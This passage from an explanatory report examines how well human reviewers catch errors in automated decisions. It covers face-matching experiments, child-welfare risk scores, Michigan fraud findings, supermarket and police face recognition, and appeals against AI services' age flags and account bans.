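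*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) describes earlier research in which people who matched faces in pairs did better than individuals, but improved less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

### Training, experience and talent

Comparing unfamiliar faces is hard for most people, so an operator who would prefer one good reviewer to two mediocre ones may struggle to find or train one. According to *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, average accuracy in laboratory tests is often between 60% and 90%, even when both pictures are clear and stay on the screen. Training courses that last hours or days raise accuracy by around 6% or not at all.

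Job experience does not reliably help. Mueller and colleagues cite studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better than untrained people. One study found that German passport officers did better than novices, but those who had been in the job longest tended to do worse, so the officers' advantage may come from their initial training.

Forensic facial examiners and super-recognisers are reliably better at comparing faces. Examiners learn to distrust their overall impression and compare features one at a time, such as the shape of an ear or the position of a scar. Super-recognisers have an unusual talent for faces. Edakoth and colleagues expect trained examiners to catch more wrong matches than their volunteers, who caught four in five. But an examiner can spend weeks or months on one comparison, while a guard or border officer has seconds, and few employers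 pay for the expertise or the time.

Testing staff first and selecting the most talented is cheaper, though it may achieve less than employers hope. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* tried several selection rules on a realistic task and found surprisingly modest gains in accuracy. Statistically combining the decisions of several team members improved accuracy further. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports that combining one person's repeated decisions about the same faces also helps, which suggests that some mistakes are momentary lapses and not caused by misleading faces. A second look can correct a lapse, but when two people look nearly identical, it is more useful to check something other than the face, such as a date of birth.

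### When reviewers see the machine's answer

In confirmation review, the reviewer knows from the start that the program has found a match. Howard and colleagues measured how this knowledge affects people's answers. They gave volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of them true matches, and analysed the answers of 343 people. Some saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or from another human. Half of these volunteers saw each pair with one label and half saw it with the other, so the labels carried no information.

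| Label | Wrong matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much evidence people wanted, by as much as the step from "not sure" to "somewhat certain this is the same person", but did not measurably affect how well people told the pairs apart. Most people kept their own view but moved towards the label in doubtful cases, which is a mild form of automation bias.

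Labels attributed to a human had the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). Pairs of reviewers should therefore answer separately, because their errors will overlap even more if the second can see what the first decided.

The machine's answer influences reviewers more when the task is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a larger effect when masks covered the faces. People also rely on the machine more when they are rushed. In an experiment by Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 people saw each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds and gave an answer, then learned a simulated system's decision and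 answered again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

The advice raised participants' average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. Copying the system every time would have given them 92.3%, so they must have often overruled it when it was right. On the six pairs the system got wrong, their accuracy fell because they abandoned correct answers. When their first answer had been a guess, they switched to the system's side in 30% of cases where it was right and 33% where it was wrong. When they had been definite, they switched in 6.7% of cases either way. These shares are only a rough guide because they include cases where the person and the system already agreed, but they provide little evidence that people could tell which advice was bad. The photographs had also disappeared by then, so participants couldn't check the faces again, and a reviewer who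 can recheck the evidence has a better chance of catching mistakes.

It is slightly odd to judge reviewers by whether they match the accuracy of the system that advises them, though researchers usually count a lower score as a failure. Someone who copied the 92.3% system on every pair would be more accurate than nearly every participant but would never catch a mistake. An operator should let such a system decide alone if the goal is the highest accuracy. Using reviewers to catch its mistakes means accepting that they will also overturn some correct decisions.

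How often the program is wrong also affects how many of its mistakes a reviewer catches. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed about 25% of mismatched faces when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. If the miss rate also doubled for the 1,000 alerts above, one in ten of which is wrong, a reviewer would miss about 42 wrong alerts instead of 21. With flags for planned violence, it is the correct flags that are rare, and a reviewer who has dismissed a hundred harmless conversations in a row may well dismiss the dangerous one too.

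In their own experiments, Mueller and colleagues made 10% of the pairs mismatches and used a real program that classified every pair correctly. They told participants that the program had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests, but nobody followed it consistently enough to get a perfect score. One group saw only "match" or "mismatch", while the other also saw a similarity score. Both groups were equally good at distinguishing matches from mismatches, but the group without scores shifted towards answering "match" and became overconfident about borderline pairs. Showing the score therefore seems worthwhile when the main concern is that reviewers will accept a wrong match without question.

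### Biased recommendations

Reviewers may also face a program whose recommendations are skewed against a group. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 professionals in personnel and banking in Germany and Italy. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

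A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told these two groups which kind of program they had, and the two groups followed the recommendations equally often.

Without a program, the professionals slightly favoured women. They showed no gender preference with the fair program and favoured men with the generic one. Their preferences about nationality remained even with the fair program. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

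Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a program even when it would do better, rather than automation bias, because the professionals often ignored the advice. Even when a program rated one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But a group can ignore most of the advice and still end up with biased results, because a small influence repeated over hundreds of decisions adds up, even if no single decision would look suspicious to a supervisor.

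The payments weaken the conclusion somewhat. Most participants would have earned more by following either program completely, so unlike a recruiter bound by discrimination law, they had a reason to accept biased advice. But participants said in later interviews that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, so the incentive may be more realistic than it seems. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override a program.

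### When a person improves on the program

The experiments so far cover only a few tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, a program alone and the two together. On average, people with a program did 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

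That average hides a sharp divide. Where people alone outperformed the program, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the program was better, adding a person cost 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from one research team, which used the same design and a program of the same accuracy for different tasks:

| | Program alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
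| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

People who are good at a task probably also know better when to trust themselves. If so, reviewers are least able to catch mistakes in the tasks that operators have the most reason to automate. Explaining the program's answer or stating its confidence made no significant difference on average.

The results varied enormously between experiments, and few of the set-ups resembled a working review team. Most experiments measured accuracy, which counts both kinds of error equally. A reviewer who lowers accuracy can still be worth employing if the errors she prevents are worse than the ones she introduces, as with the 79 wrong alerts above. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and programs have since improved faster than people, so more tasks now resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task.

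### Overriding faulty scores in child welfare

The strongest evidence for human review comes from a mistake in a real system. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. From August 2016, a program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. It also displayed a "mandatory" label for the families it rated highest-risk, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close those cases without an investigation.

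Some of the scores were wrong because a fault in the database queries returned zeros for parts of a family's history. Deliberately giving screeners wrong scores would be unethical, but these errors were accidental. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what the screeners did.

The screeners caught many scores that were too low. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those with an understated score to investigation, and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these decisions, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with understated scores, compared with 15% of the rest. Families who should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated regardless of the displayed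 score.

There is weaker evidence that screeners resisted scores that were too high, which is the error that matters to a wrongly flagged family. Screeners overrode the mandatory label more often when it was a mistake, but they still investigated 57% of the families who had it by mistake, compared with 66% of all families with the label. Some of the mislabeled families may have needed an investigation anyway, since a "wrong" score here means only that it differed from the one the program should have calculated.

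De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners heard the call itself, which the program did not use. They had the access and time to look up the family's records, including the history that the program had mistakenly read as zero. They had also learned to judge cases before the program arrived. New staff who have always worked with a score might do worse, which the researchers highlight as an open question.

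The face experiments gave reviewers none of these advantages. A volunteer comparing two photographs has the same evidence as the program and is usually worse at interpreting it. The screeners had evidence the program lacked, so even a screener who was less accurate than the program could notice a mistake. This difference probably explains more of the contrast than the screeners' being professionals, since professionals can also do badly with faces.

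### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's final review in 2017 reversed 85% of the program's own fraud findings and 44% of those involving an investigator. These rates look like a direct comparison of decisions made with and without people.

Many accounts, including an explainer by the University of Michigan (2024), instead give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier, partial review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state had checked 22,427 of 53,633 automated cases and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). If the 40,195 cases in the final review included those 22,427, the state reversed only about three quarters of the rest. The 85% figure is better because it covers more cases.

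The explainer also puts the number of wrongly accused people at about 40,000. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) gave the same number for everyone whose case was under review. Some of the fraud findings stood, so 40,000 is probably too high for the number of people the review cleared.

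The two groups of cases very likely differed from the start, so the investigators' work probably doesn't explain all of the drop from 85% to 44%. If the flags that reached the investigators had been as unreliable as the rest, 85 of every 100 would have been wrong. To end up with 44% wrong, the investigators would have had to throw out at least 86% of the wrong flags, even if they kept every right one. It is hard to believe that staff working with a faulty rule did better than Edakoth's volunteers did at the strict setting.

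By May 2017, according to its interim report, the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding was based on averaging someone's wages over a whole quarter. For example, a worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose her job and claim benefits for the other eight. Her wages average $500 a week over the quarter, so she appears to have worked throughout and lied about it. An investigator who used the same calculation would reach the same result as the program, no matter how carefully she did it.

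Some reversals don't prove that the claimant was innocent. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency dropped these cases unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers never did. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. Some of the original investigators could have learned it by phoning the claimant before making an accusation.

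## Face matches checked by staff in shops and by police

A supermarket worker who receives a face match alert can check it only while the shopper is still in the store, usually by approaching him in the aisle, whereas a fraud investigator can phone the claimant before accusing anyone.

### A trial in 25 New Zealand supermarkets

Stores in the Foodstuffs North Island co-operative tested live facial recognition technology (FRT) from 8 February to 7 September 2024, while New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner ran an inquiry. Its *FRT Inquiry* (2025) reports that the cameras made 225,972,004 scans, including repeat scans of the same people. The system raised 1,742 alerts, and staff confirmed 1,208 of them. Each store averaged one alert every three days, so the number of alerts can't explain the mistakes staff made.

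Each store kept its own watchlist of people who had been violent or caused other serious harm. The program compared every visitor's face with those on the list and gave each comparison a similarity score. If the score reached the threshold, at first 90%, staff received an alert on a handheld device. Two trained staff members then had to verify the match, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*. Foodstuffs North Island reported that staff asked the person to leave in just under half of cases, only watched them in about a quarter and took no action in another quarter.

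The device showed an extreme close-up of the face, without hair or clothing. According to interest.co.nz's *Facial recognition technology trial reduced violence in supermarkets*, the regulator thought this made it harder to find and identify the right person in the store. A worker might correctly confirm that a banned man had come in but still struggle to tell which customer he was.

The best-known mistake happened in Rotorua on 2 April 2024. Te Ani Solomon told the NZ Herald that she was shopping with her teenage son on her 47th birthday when two male staff approached her in the meat section. *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* (O'Shea, 2024) reports that the store banned her even though she showed identification. The store later called the incident a "genuine case of human error".

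Identification didn't settle the matter because watchlist entries don't always include a name. Under the current procedure, set out in Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026), an entry contains a face and a description of what the person did, with a name only if the store has one. When an entry has no name, a driving licence cannot contradict it, and staff have to go back to comparing two faces.

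### How one mistake became nine

When the trial ended, the retailer announced "one well reported case of misidentification" and four cases in which it had established a customer's identity "after we spoke to them". O'Shea, writing for the consumer organisation Consumer NZ, pointed out that these four were also mistakes, because staff had spoken to the wrong person after an alert. O'Shea also objected to calculating the error rate from all the alerts, since staff had approached only about half the people flagged. Five mistakes therefore meant 1 in 175 approaches, whereas the retailer's figures suggested a rate of 1 in about 1,750 alerts.

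By December 2024 the count had risen again. Scarlatti, the firm that evaluated the trial, found that staff had wrongly approached nine people and told two of them to leave. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) says Scarlatti attributed all nine mistakes to failures in the human process. Roughly 1 in 97 of the approximately 870 approaches was a mistake.

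Nine is a minimum, because the stores kept poor records. Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, quotes the regulator's full report, which lists up to 13 failed checks. In these cases, staff either approached someone without two people verifying the match or discovered afterwards that they had the wrong person. In another 31 cases, staff approached the person but did not record whether the match was right. The notes on a further 73 were unclear in other ways.

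Sagen adds all of these together to get 117 potential failures. That total is a fair criticism of the record-keeping but much too high as an estimate of wrong approaches, because a missing note doesn't mean the shopper was innocent. If all 31 undocumented approaches and all 13 failed checks involved the wrong person, the error rate would be about 5% of approaches. The true figure is probably closer to 1%, because innocent people tend to protest when a shop accuses them of being a banned offender, and staff would remember that.

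The retailer's lawyer said that with 1,742 alerts, "we've gotten it right over 98% of the time". Staff confirmed only 69% of those alerts. The 98% figure holds only if every alert counts as right unless it is known to have led staff to approach the wrong person, even when staff dismissed the alert.

### The 534 alerts that staff did not confirm

Some of the other 534 alerts were surely wrong matches that the reviewers caught, but an alert could also go unconfirmed because the shopper left before a second person had looked, or because nobody completed the record. The retailer said staff took no action after about a quarter of alerts, or roughly 440. This is about 100 fewer than went unconfirmed, so staff seem to have watched or approached some people without a recorded confirmation. The gap is close to the 104 alerts with unclear or incomplete notes, though the retailer's figure is too rough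 to prove that they are the same cases.

The share of wrong matches that staff caught is therefore unknown. If all 534 were wrong matches and staff missed nine more, they caught 98%. If only 40 were wrong, they caught 40 out of 49, or 82%, which is about the same as Edakoth's untrained volunteers in the laboratory. Both figures assume that each of the nine mistakes began with a wrong match, but in some cases the match may have been correct and staff approached the wrong person.

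An auditor could answer the question by comparing the faces again in a sample of confirmed and unconfirmed alerts, but the system deletes the shopper's image at midnight on the day of the alert and leaves it out of the record it emails to head office. Quick deletion protects shoppers' privacy, including that of people wrongly matched, but it destroys the evidence needed to check the reviewers. Keeping a small random sample of alert images for a few days would be a reasonable compromise.

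Another weakness is that staff update the alert to confirm the match only after they have dealt with it, when they already know how the confrontation went. If both reviewers had to enter their decisions separately before anyone approached the shopper, the record would show what each believed at the time.

### A higher threshold

During the trial, the stores raised the threshold from 90% to 92.5% after two misidentifications harmed the people involved. They also improved the watchlist photographs, the rules for checking alerts and the training. Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* quotes the regulator as finding "no further harmful incidents" after these changes. That is encouraging, but two incidents are too few to show a trend, and nobody can tell which of the changes helped. Poor image quality had contributed to at least one serious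 misidentification, so better photographs may have helped as much as the higher threshold.

These percentages are easy to misread. The regulator's announcement calls 92.5% the "likelihood of the images matching", while the law firm Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future* describes a score for how similar two faces are. The law firm's description fits the results better. If the score were a probability, more than nine in ten alerts should have been correct, but staff confirmed only 69%. A worker who reads the score as a 92.5% chance of a match has less reason to look closely.

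The stores have since moved the threshold to 93%. The regulator had recommended at least 92.5%, and possibly 94% for permanent use.

### What the stores gained

Foodstuffs argues that a small group of people cause much of the trouble. Repeat offenders committed 58% of the recorded crime in the stores with cameras between 2023 and 2025, and guards who rely on memory may be off shift when an offender returns. Scarlatti estimated that the trial cut serious harm, which includes assault, abuse and disorderly conduct, by 16%, or about 100 events. It attributed about half of the reduction to staff approaching known offenders before they could do more harm, and the rest to offenders staying away.

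If the estimate is right, the stores prevented about 11 serious events for each known wrong approach. Even if there were 44 wrong approaches, they would have prevented more than two serious events for each. Being wrongly accused in a store is humiliating, but most people would accept some risk of it to prevent assaults. The regulator concluded that the safeguards had reduced the intrusion on privacy to an acceptable level.

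The estimate is open to question. If 100 fewer events was a 16% cut, the 25 stores would otherwise have had about 625 in seven months. O'Shea questioned an earlier estimate of 130 prevented incidents, noting that the retailer had reported only 130 cases of assault or abuse across all 320 of its stores in the six months to March 2024. Scarlatti counted a broader category of events, which may explain much of the difference, but the retailer refused to release the data needed to check this. According to Sagen, the comparison stores also lost interest and stopped reporting regularly, so the evaluators had to rely more on changes over time.

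Physical violence occurred in 12 of 85 incidents in the first half of the trial and one of 48 in the second, though these numbers are small. Over the whole period to July 2026, the evaluator estimates a 13% reduction in serious harm, or 369 incidents.

The cameras probably also led staff to approach more innocent people than before, because they approached more people overall, according to the evaluator quoted by Sagen. Guards working from memory misidentify shoppers too, but nobody counted how often. The stores also did not record the ethnicity of the people they wrongly approached, so the trial could not test whether Māori and Pacific shoppers were misidentified more often, as the regulator feared.

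The supermarket chain Woolworths is also testing face recognition in two Auckland stores after a 360% rise in incidents involving weapons over four years, according to News Wire's *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets* (2026).

### Three ejections from Sainsbury's

Sainsbury's, the second-largest supermarket chain in Britain, buys its facial recognition system from Facewatch. It planned to expand the system from about 55 stores to as many as 200 by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *Sainsbury’s expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026).

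In January 2026, staff in a London Sainsbury's told Warren Rajah to leave. Facewatch told Eastern Eye that a member of staff had "approached the wrong customer" and that Rajah was not in its database. Asian Trader's *Debate heats up over facial tech as innocent shopper left humiliated* reports that Sainsbury's also said the system had not given a wrong signal.

On 6 August, security staff at a Sainsbury's in Dulwich, south London, misidentified another shopper. Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, was buying drinks and snacks at a self-checkout when they refused to serve him, citing an alleged incident earlier that week. They asked him to leave and directed him to Facewatch, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*. Sainsbury's apologised and said that employees had mishandled a valid alert. It paused the cameras in that store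 but continued the rollout elsewhere (Neerman, 2026, *Sainsbury’s sticks with facial recognition despite “false shoplifter” controversy*).

A third case followed in November, when staff in Bromley escorted out Monia Indge, who has terminal cancer, after confusing her with someone the system had flagged. Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reports that she was banned from Sainsbury's stores nationwide.

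An innocent shopper can end up outside the door in two quite different ways, and a wrong match that staff catch harms nobody in this way:

| | Program's match | Staff's check | Person approached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong match, caught | Wrong | Rejects it | Nobody |
| Wrong match, wrongly confirmed | Wrong | Accepts it | The innocent person in the alert |
| Right match, wrong approach | Right | Accepts it | A bystander |

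The companies say Rajah was a bystander. Sainsbury's called the Dulwich alert valid, which suggests that Arnold was one too, but Big Brother Watch says in *Sainsbury’s pause live facial recognition in one shop following an error* (2026) that the system wrongly flagged him. The image that set off the alert would resolve the dispute, because it shows either Arnold or another man.

A more accurate program or a stricter threshold would reduce wrong matches, and better reviewers would catch more of those that remain. None of these changes would stop a guard from walking up to the wrong man after a correct alert. To prevent that, the guard needs a picture that includes the shopper's clothes, or has to be the person who checked the match. The current New Zealand procedure lets stores use contracted guards to act on an alert that two staff members have confirmed, so the guard who confronts the shopper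 may never have compared the faces.

"Human error" covers both kinds of wrongful ejection. If the rules require staff to approve every match, every wrong match that leads to an ejection is also a human error, and blaming the last person involved hides the program's part in it.

### The claim of 99.98% accuracy

After the Dulwich case, Sainsbury's said that the system was 99.98% accurate and that a trained manager had to review each potential match, according to Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026). The accuracy figure means little unless we know what it is a percentage of.

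Suppose 10,000 people visit a store in a day and one of them is on the watchlist. If 99.98% of the program's alerts are correct, one alert in 5,000 is wrong, and the store could go years without a wrong alert. If the program instead sorts 99.98% of visitors correctly, it makes two mistakes a day. If both are wrong alerts, they outnumber the single correct one, and 200 such stores would produce 400 wrong alerts a day. A broken camera that never raised an alert would be more accurate, at 99.99%, because its only mistake would be missing the one listed visitor.

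The results of the New Zealand trial look very different depending on whether they are calculated per scan or per alert. Even if all 534 unconfirmed alerts were wrong, about 99.9998% of scans did not lead to a false alert, but staff confirmed only 69% of the alerts.

None of these figures would include a bystander whom staff approached after a correct alert. By the retailer's account of the Dulwich case, Arnold's ejection does not lower the 99.98% figure. Shoppers would learn more from the share of confrontations that involve the wrong person, which was at least 1% in New Zealand.

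The chain's evidence of benefit also has weaknesses. Theft, aggression and antisocial behaviour fell 46% in its pilot at two stores, Bath and Sydenham, and 92% of offenders did not return, according to *Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender*. The drop is large enough to take seriously, particularly as 48% of the shop workers in a recent union survey said that a customer had threatened them. But shops tend to install cameras after a spell of high crime, and crime often falls after such a spell anyway. The 92% figure is weaker evidence because some of those offenders would have stayed away without the cameras. If the retailer also uses the cameras to count returns, it will miss any returning offender they fail to recognise.

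### Live face recognition by police

London's Metropolitan Police scans crowds from vans for people on its watchlist. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. More than a quarter were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspected rapists. In total, the force has made over 1,400 arrests with the technology, and more than 1,000 of those people have been charged or cautioned. Given these figures, it is unlikely that most of the people stopped were misidentified.

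The system raised ten false alerts that year, and none led to an arrest, according to BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Officers let four of the ten people pass and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*.

Big Brother Watch (2025), in criticizing the force, reports that the cameras scanned more than 3 million people. The ten false alerts therefore amount to about one per 300,000 faces. The group also objects that most of the people the system flagged were not wanted for arrest. This is a fair complaint about whom the police put on the list. It also implies that there were roughly 1,900 alerts or more, so the ten false ones were only about half a percent of the total.

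British Transport Police had a similar false alert rate but a precision of zero. Its cameras scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and raised one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). One alert is too few to measure precision reliably, but the result illustrates that precision can be low despite a low false alert rate when almost nobody on the watchlist walks past.

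The Metropolitan Police's good record is probably due in large part to officers being able to check more than the match. Of the people they arrested, 549 were wanted by the courts, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. A court order has a name on it, so an officer can ask the person's name, look at a bank card or licence and compare it with the order. That conversation can clear someone whom two trained supermarket workers could not.

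Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black. If 30% of the people scanned had been black and everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be about 1 in 600. The 30% is an assumption, and the make-up of the watchlist also affects who is falsely flagged, but the pattern is hard to dismiss as chance. The High Court has since upheld the force's policy without deciding this question. According to Northumbria University, the judges found that the claimant's lawyers had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of racial discrimination.

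### Arrests after a search of stored photographs

The more serious mistakes have come from investigations in which police have an image of a suspect but no name, and try to identify the person by searching a database for similar faces.

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. Press reports say that a facial recognition search had matched him to footage of the burglar and that he spent almost ten hours in custody. Thames Valley Police reportedly defended the arrest by saying that its investigators had made their own visual assessment. But they were comparing the same two images as the software, and close lookalikes tend to deceive both people and software. Checking where he was on the day of the burglary would have given investigators new evidence.

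American cases follow the same pattern. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, reportedly spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. A detective there had followed up a face match by comparing the suspect with Lipps's driving licence and social media photographs. Bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud helped to clear her.

In New York the same year, police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a face search and an identification by the victim. He was reportedly about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. This discrepancy was already in the file, so officers could have noticed it before arresting him.

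A witness's identification after a face search often doesn't independently confirm the match. The program picks out the person in the database who looks most like the culprit. Police then show the witness that person's photograph alongside photographs of several people who look less like the culprit, and ask the witness to choose. Even an honest witness with a good memory may pick the innocent lookalike.

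Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for stealing watches, after a face search matched him and a security contractor picked him out of a photo line-up. The contractor had seen only the video of the theft. Under a 2024 settlement, officers may no longer arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a line-up. They need other evidence linking the person to the crime before they show the photograph to a witness. Police will lose some correct leads under this rule, because a face on a video is sometimes the only evidence.

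## How a wrongly flagged person gets the decision corrected

Bank records helped clear Angela Lipps because they provided evidence that a face comparison could not. People wrongly flagged by an online service also need evidence that the flag is wrong. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can show an identity document, so nobody has to judge whether her story is believable. But a father whose account Google closes over a medical photograph of his son has no document that proves why he took it, so he has to persuade a reviewer on appeal.

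### Proof of age

ChatGPT's teen version covers accounts that age prediction flags and, since August 2026, anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It restricts violence, sexual role play, depictions of self-harm, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, adds that the chatbot should not use romantic language, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. These limits don't affect help with school algebra, but the nurse from the earlier example may notice them if she asks about injuries she treats at work.

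An adult whom OpenAI's age prediction has wrongly classified as a minor has to verify her age through Persona to correct the decision. Persona deletes her selfie or identity document within seven days and gives OpenAI only her date of birth or an estimate of her age. A selfie yields only another estimate, so an adult with a young face may fail and need a document. Once she passes, the correction is permanent because OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account.

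Not everybody can use this route. In January 2026 OpenAI promised that adults in the wrong version would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age, but by November it was telling users that availability varied by account. Adults can verify at any time if a new prediction has moved them out of the adult version. Others have to check whether their settings offer the option, and a fault in the mobile app was showing it to people who could not use it. Adults can verify with a selfie or a document, so those who lack a camera or an accepted document have only one way to do it.

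Some wrongly flagged adults could verify their age but refuse. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes one Reddit user who called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies" and cites another who threatened to cancel a subscription. OpenAI therefore cannot work out how many adults it has wrongly flagged by counting those who verify.

### Errors and the cautious default

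OpenAI's posts about age prediction give no error rates. The best-known figure comes from a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites that report as saying the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-age users a week, that would be about 12 million people. "At times" suggests the rate varied, and it may have changed since.

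The evidence on adults wrongly placed in the teen version is only anecdotal. TechRadar reports that "more than a few" subscribers were affected. For every 100 million adult users, each percentage point in the false positive rate would mean a million adults misclassified.

Treating users as minors when their age is uncertain causes more adults to be wrongly flagged. When OpenAI announced this policy in September 2025, it conceded that asking for identity documents was a privacy compromise for adults.

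Easy correction strengthens the case for such caution. In an earlier example, an adult gave a wrong flag a weight of 10 and a missed minor a weight of 20, and so wanted a threshold of 0.33. Suppose 80% of wrongly flagged adults can clear themselves, which lowers the weight of their wrong flags to 1, while the other 20% stay in the teen version at the full weight of 10. The average weight of a wrong flag falls to 2.8, and the best threshold falls to 2.8 / 22.8, or about 0.12. The service now flags more adults, including more of those who cannot verify, who are worse off because other people can clear themselves easily.

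The default also catches fewer teenagers than its description suggests. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) reports that Common Sense Media's testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts over a week, mentioning puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even after they repeatedly wrote that they were 13. A week may be too short for a system that relies on patterns of use, and the test doesn't measure how often the system misses teenagers. But a user who says she is 13 surely creates the doubt that is supposed to trigger the default.

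### What happens to the documents

Asking wrongly flagged people to submit identity documents creates a collection of documents that hackers can steal. In October 2025 Discord confirmed that hackers had taken photos of government identity documents belonging to about 70,000 users. According to SecurityWeek, Discord said that a vendor had used these photos to review age-related appeals, the process that wrongly flagged adults are supposed to use. The hackers also took names, email addresses, billing information and messages, and claimed to have more than two million identity photos.

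It is unclear who lost the documents. Fortune (2026) reports that Discord blamed 5CA, a customer service contractor. According to Proton, a company that sells privacy software, 5CA denied that it had handled the documents or been hacked, but admitted that human error might have played a part. If the companies disagree, a user who uploads a passport to contest her age can hardly be expected to know which contractor will hold it.

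Deleting documents quickly limits how many a thief can steal. If 10,000 people a day upload a document and the company deletes each one after seven days, a thief finds at most 70,000. If the company deletes nothing for a year, the thief finds 3.65 million. Persona's seven-day limit therefore protects people substantially if Persona keeps to it, but everyone who verifies still takes some risk. An adult who only wants help with algebra might reasonably stay in the teen version.

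### What Anthropic's reversals measure

Age is unusual because governments already record it. There is no official record of whether someone meant a violent story seriously, so users banned for breaking a company's rules usually have to appeal.

Anthropic bans people for repeatedly violating its usage policy, for breaching its terms of service and for opening an account from a country it doesn't serve. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers built from its Claude models, each used to detect a particular kind of violation, and hash matching for known abuse images. A banned user can log in and fill in a form asking the company's safeguards team to investigate.

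The first four columns below come from the January and July 2026 editions of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, and the percentages are calculated from their rounded figures.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Bans appealed | Appeals reversed | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

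Nobody has checked the 96% of the company's bans that drew no appeal, so the appeal figures don't show how many bans were wrong. It doesn't follow that the classifiers got much worse because the share of appeals that succeed has tripled, or that the bans were correct because more than 99.6% of them stood.

In the invented example below, two companies publish the same figures per 100,000 bans, close to Anthropic's for 2026, but one has made twenty times as many mistakes as the other.

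| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bans | 500 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly banned people who appeal | 400 | 1,000 |
| Wrong bans reversed | 340 | 350 |
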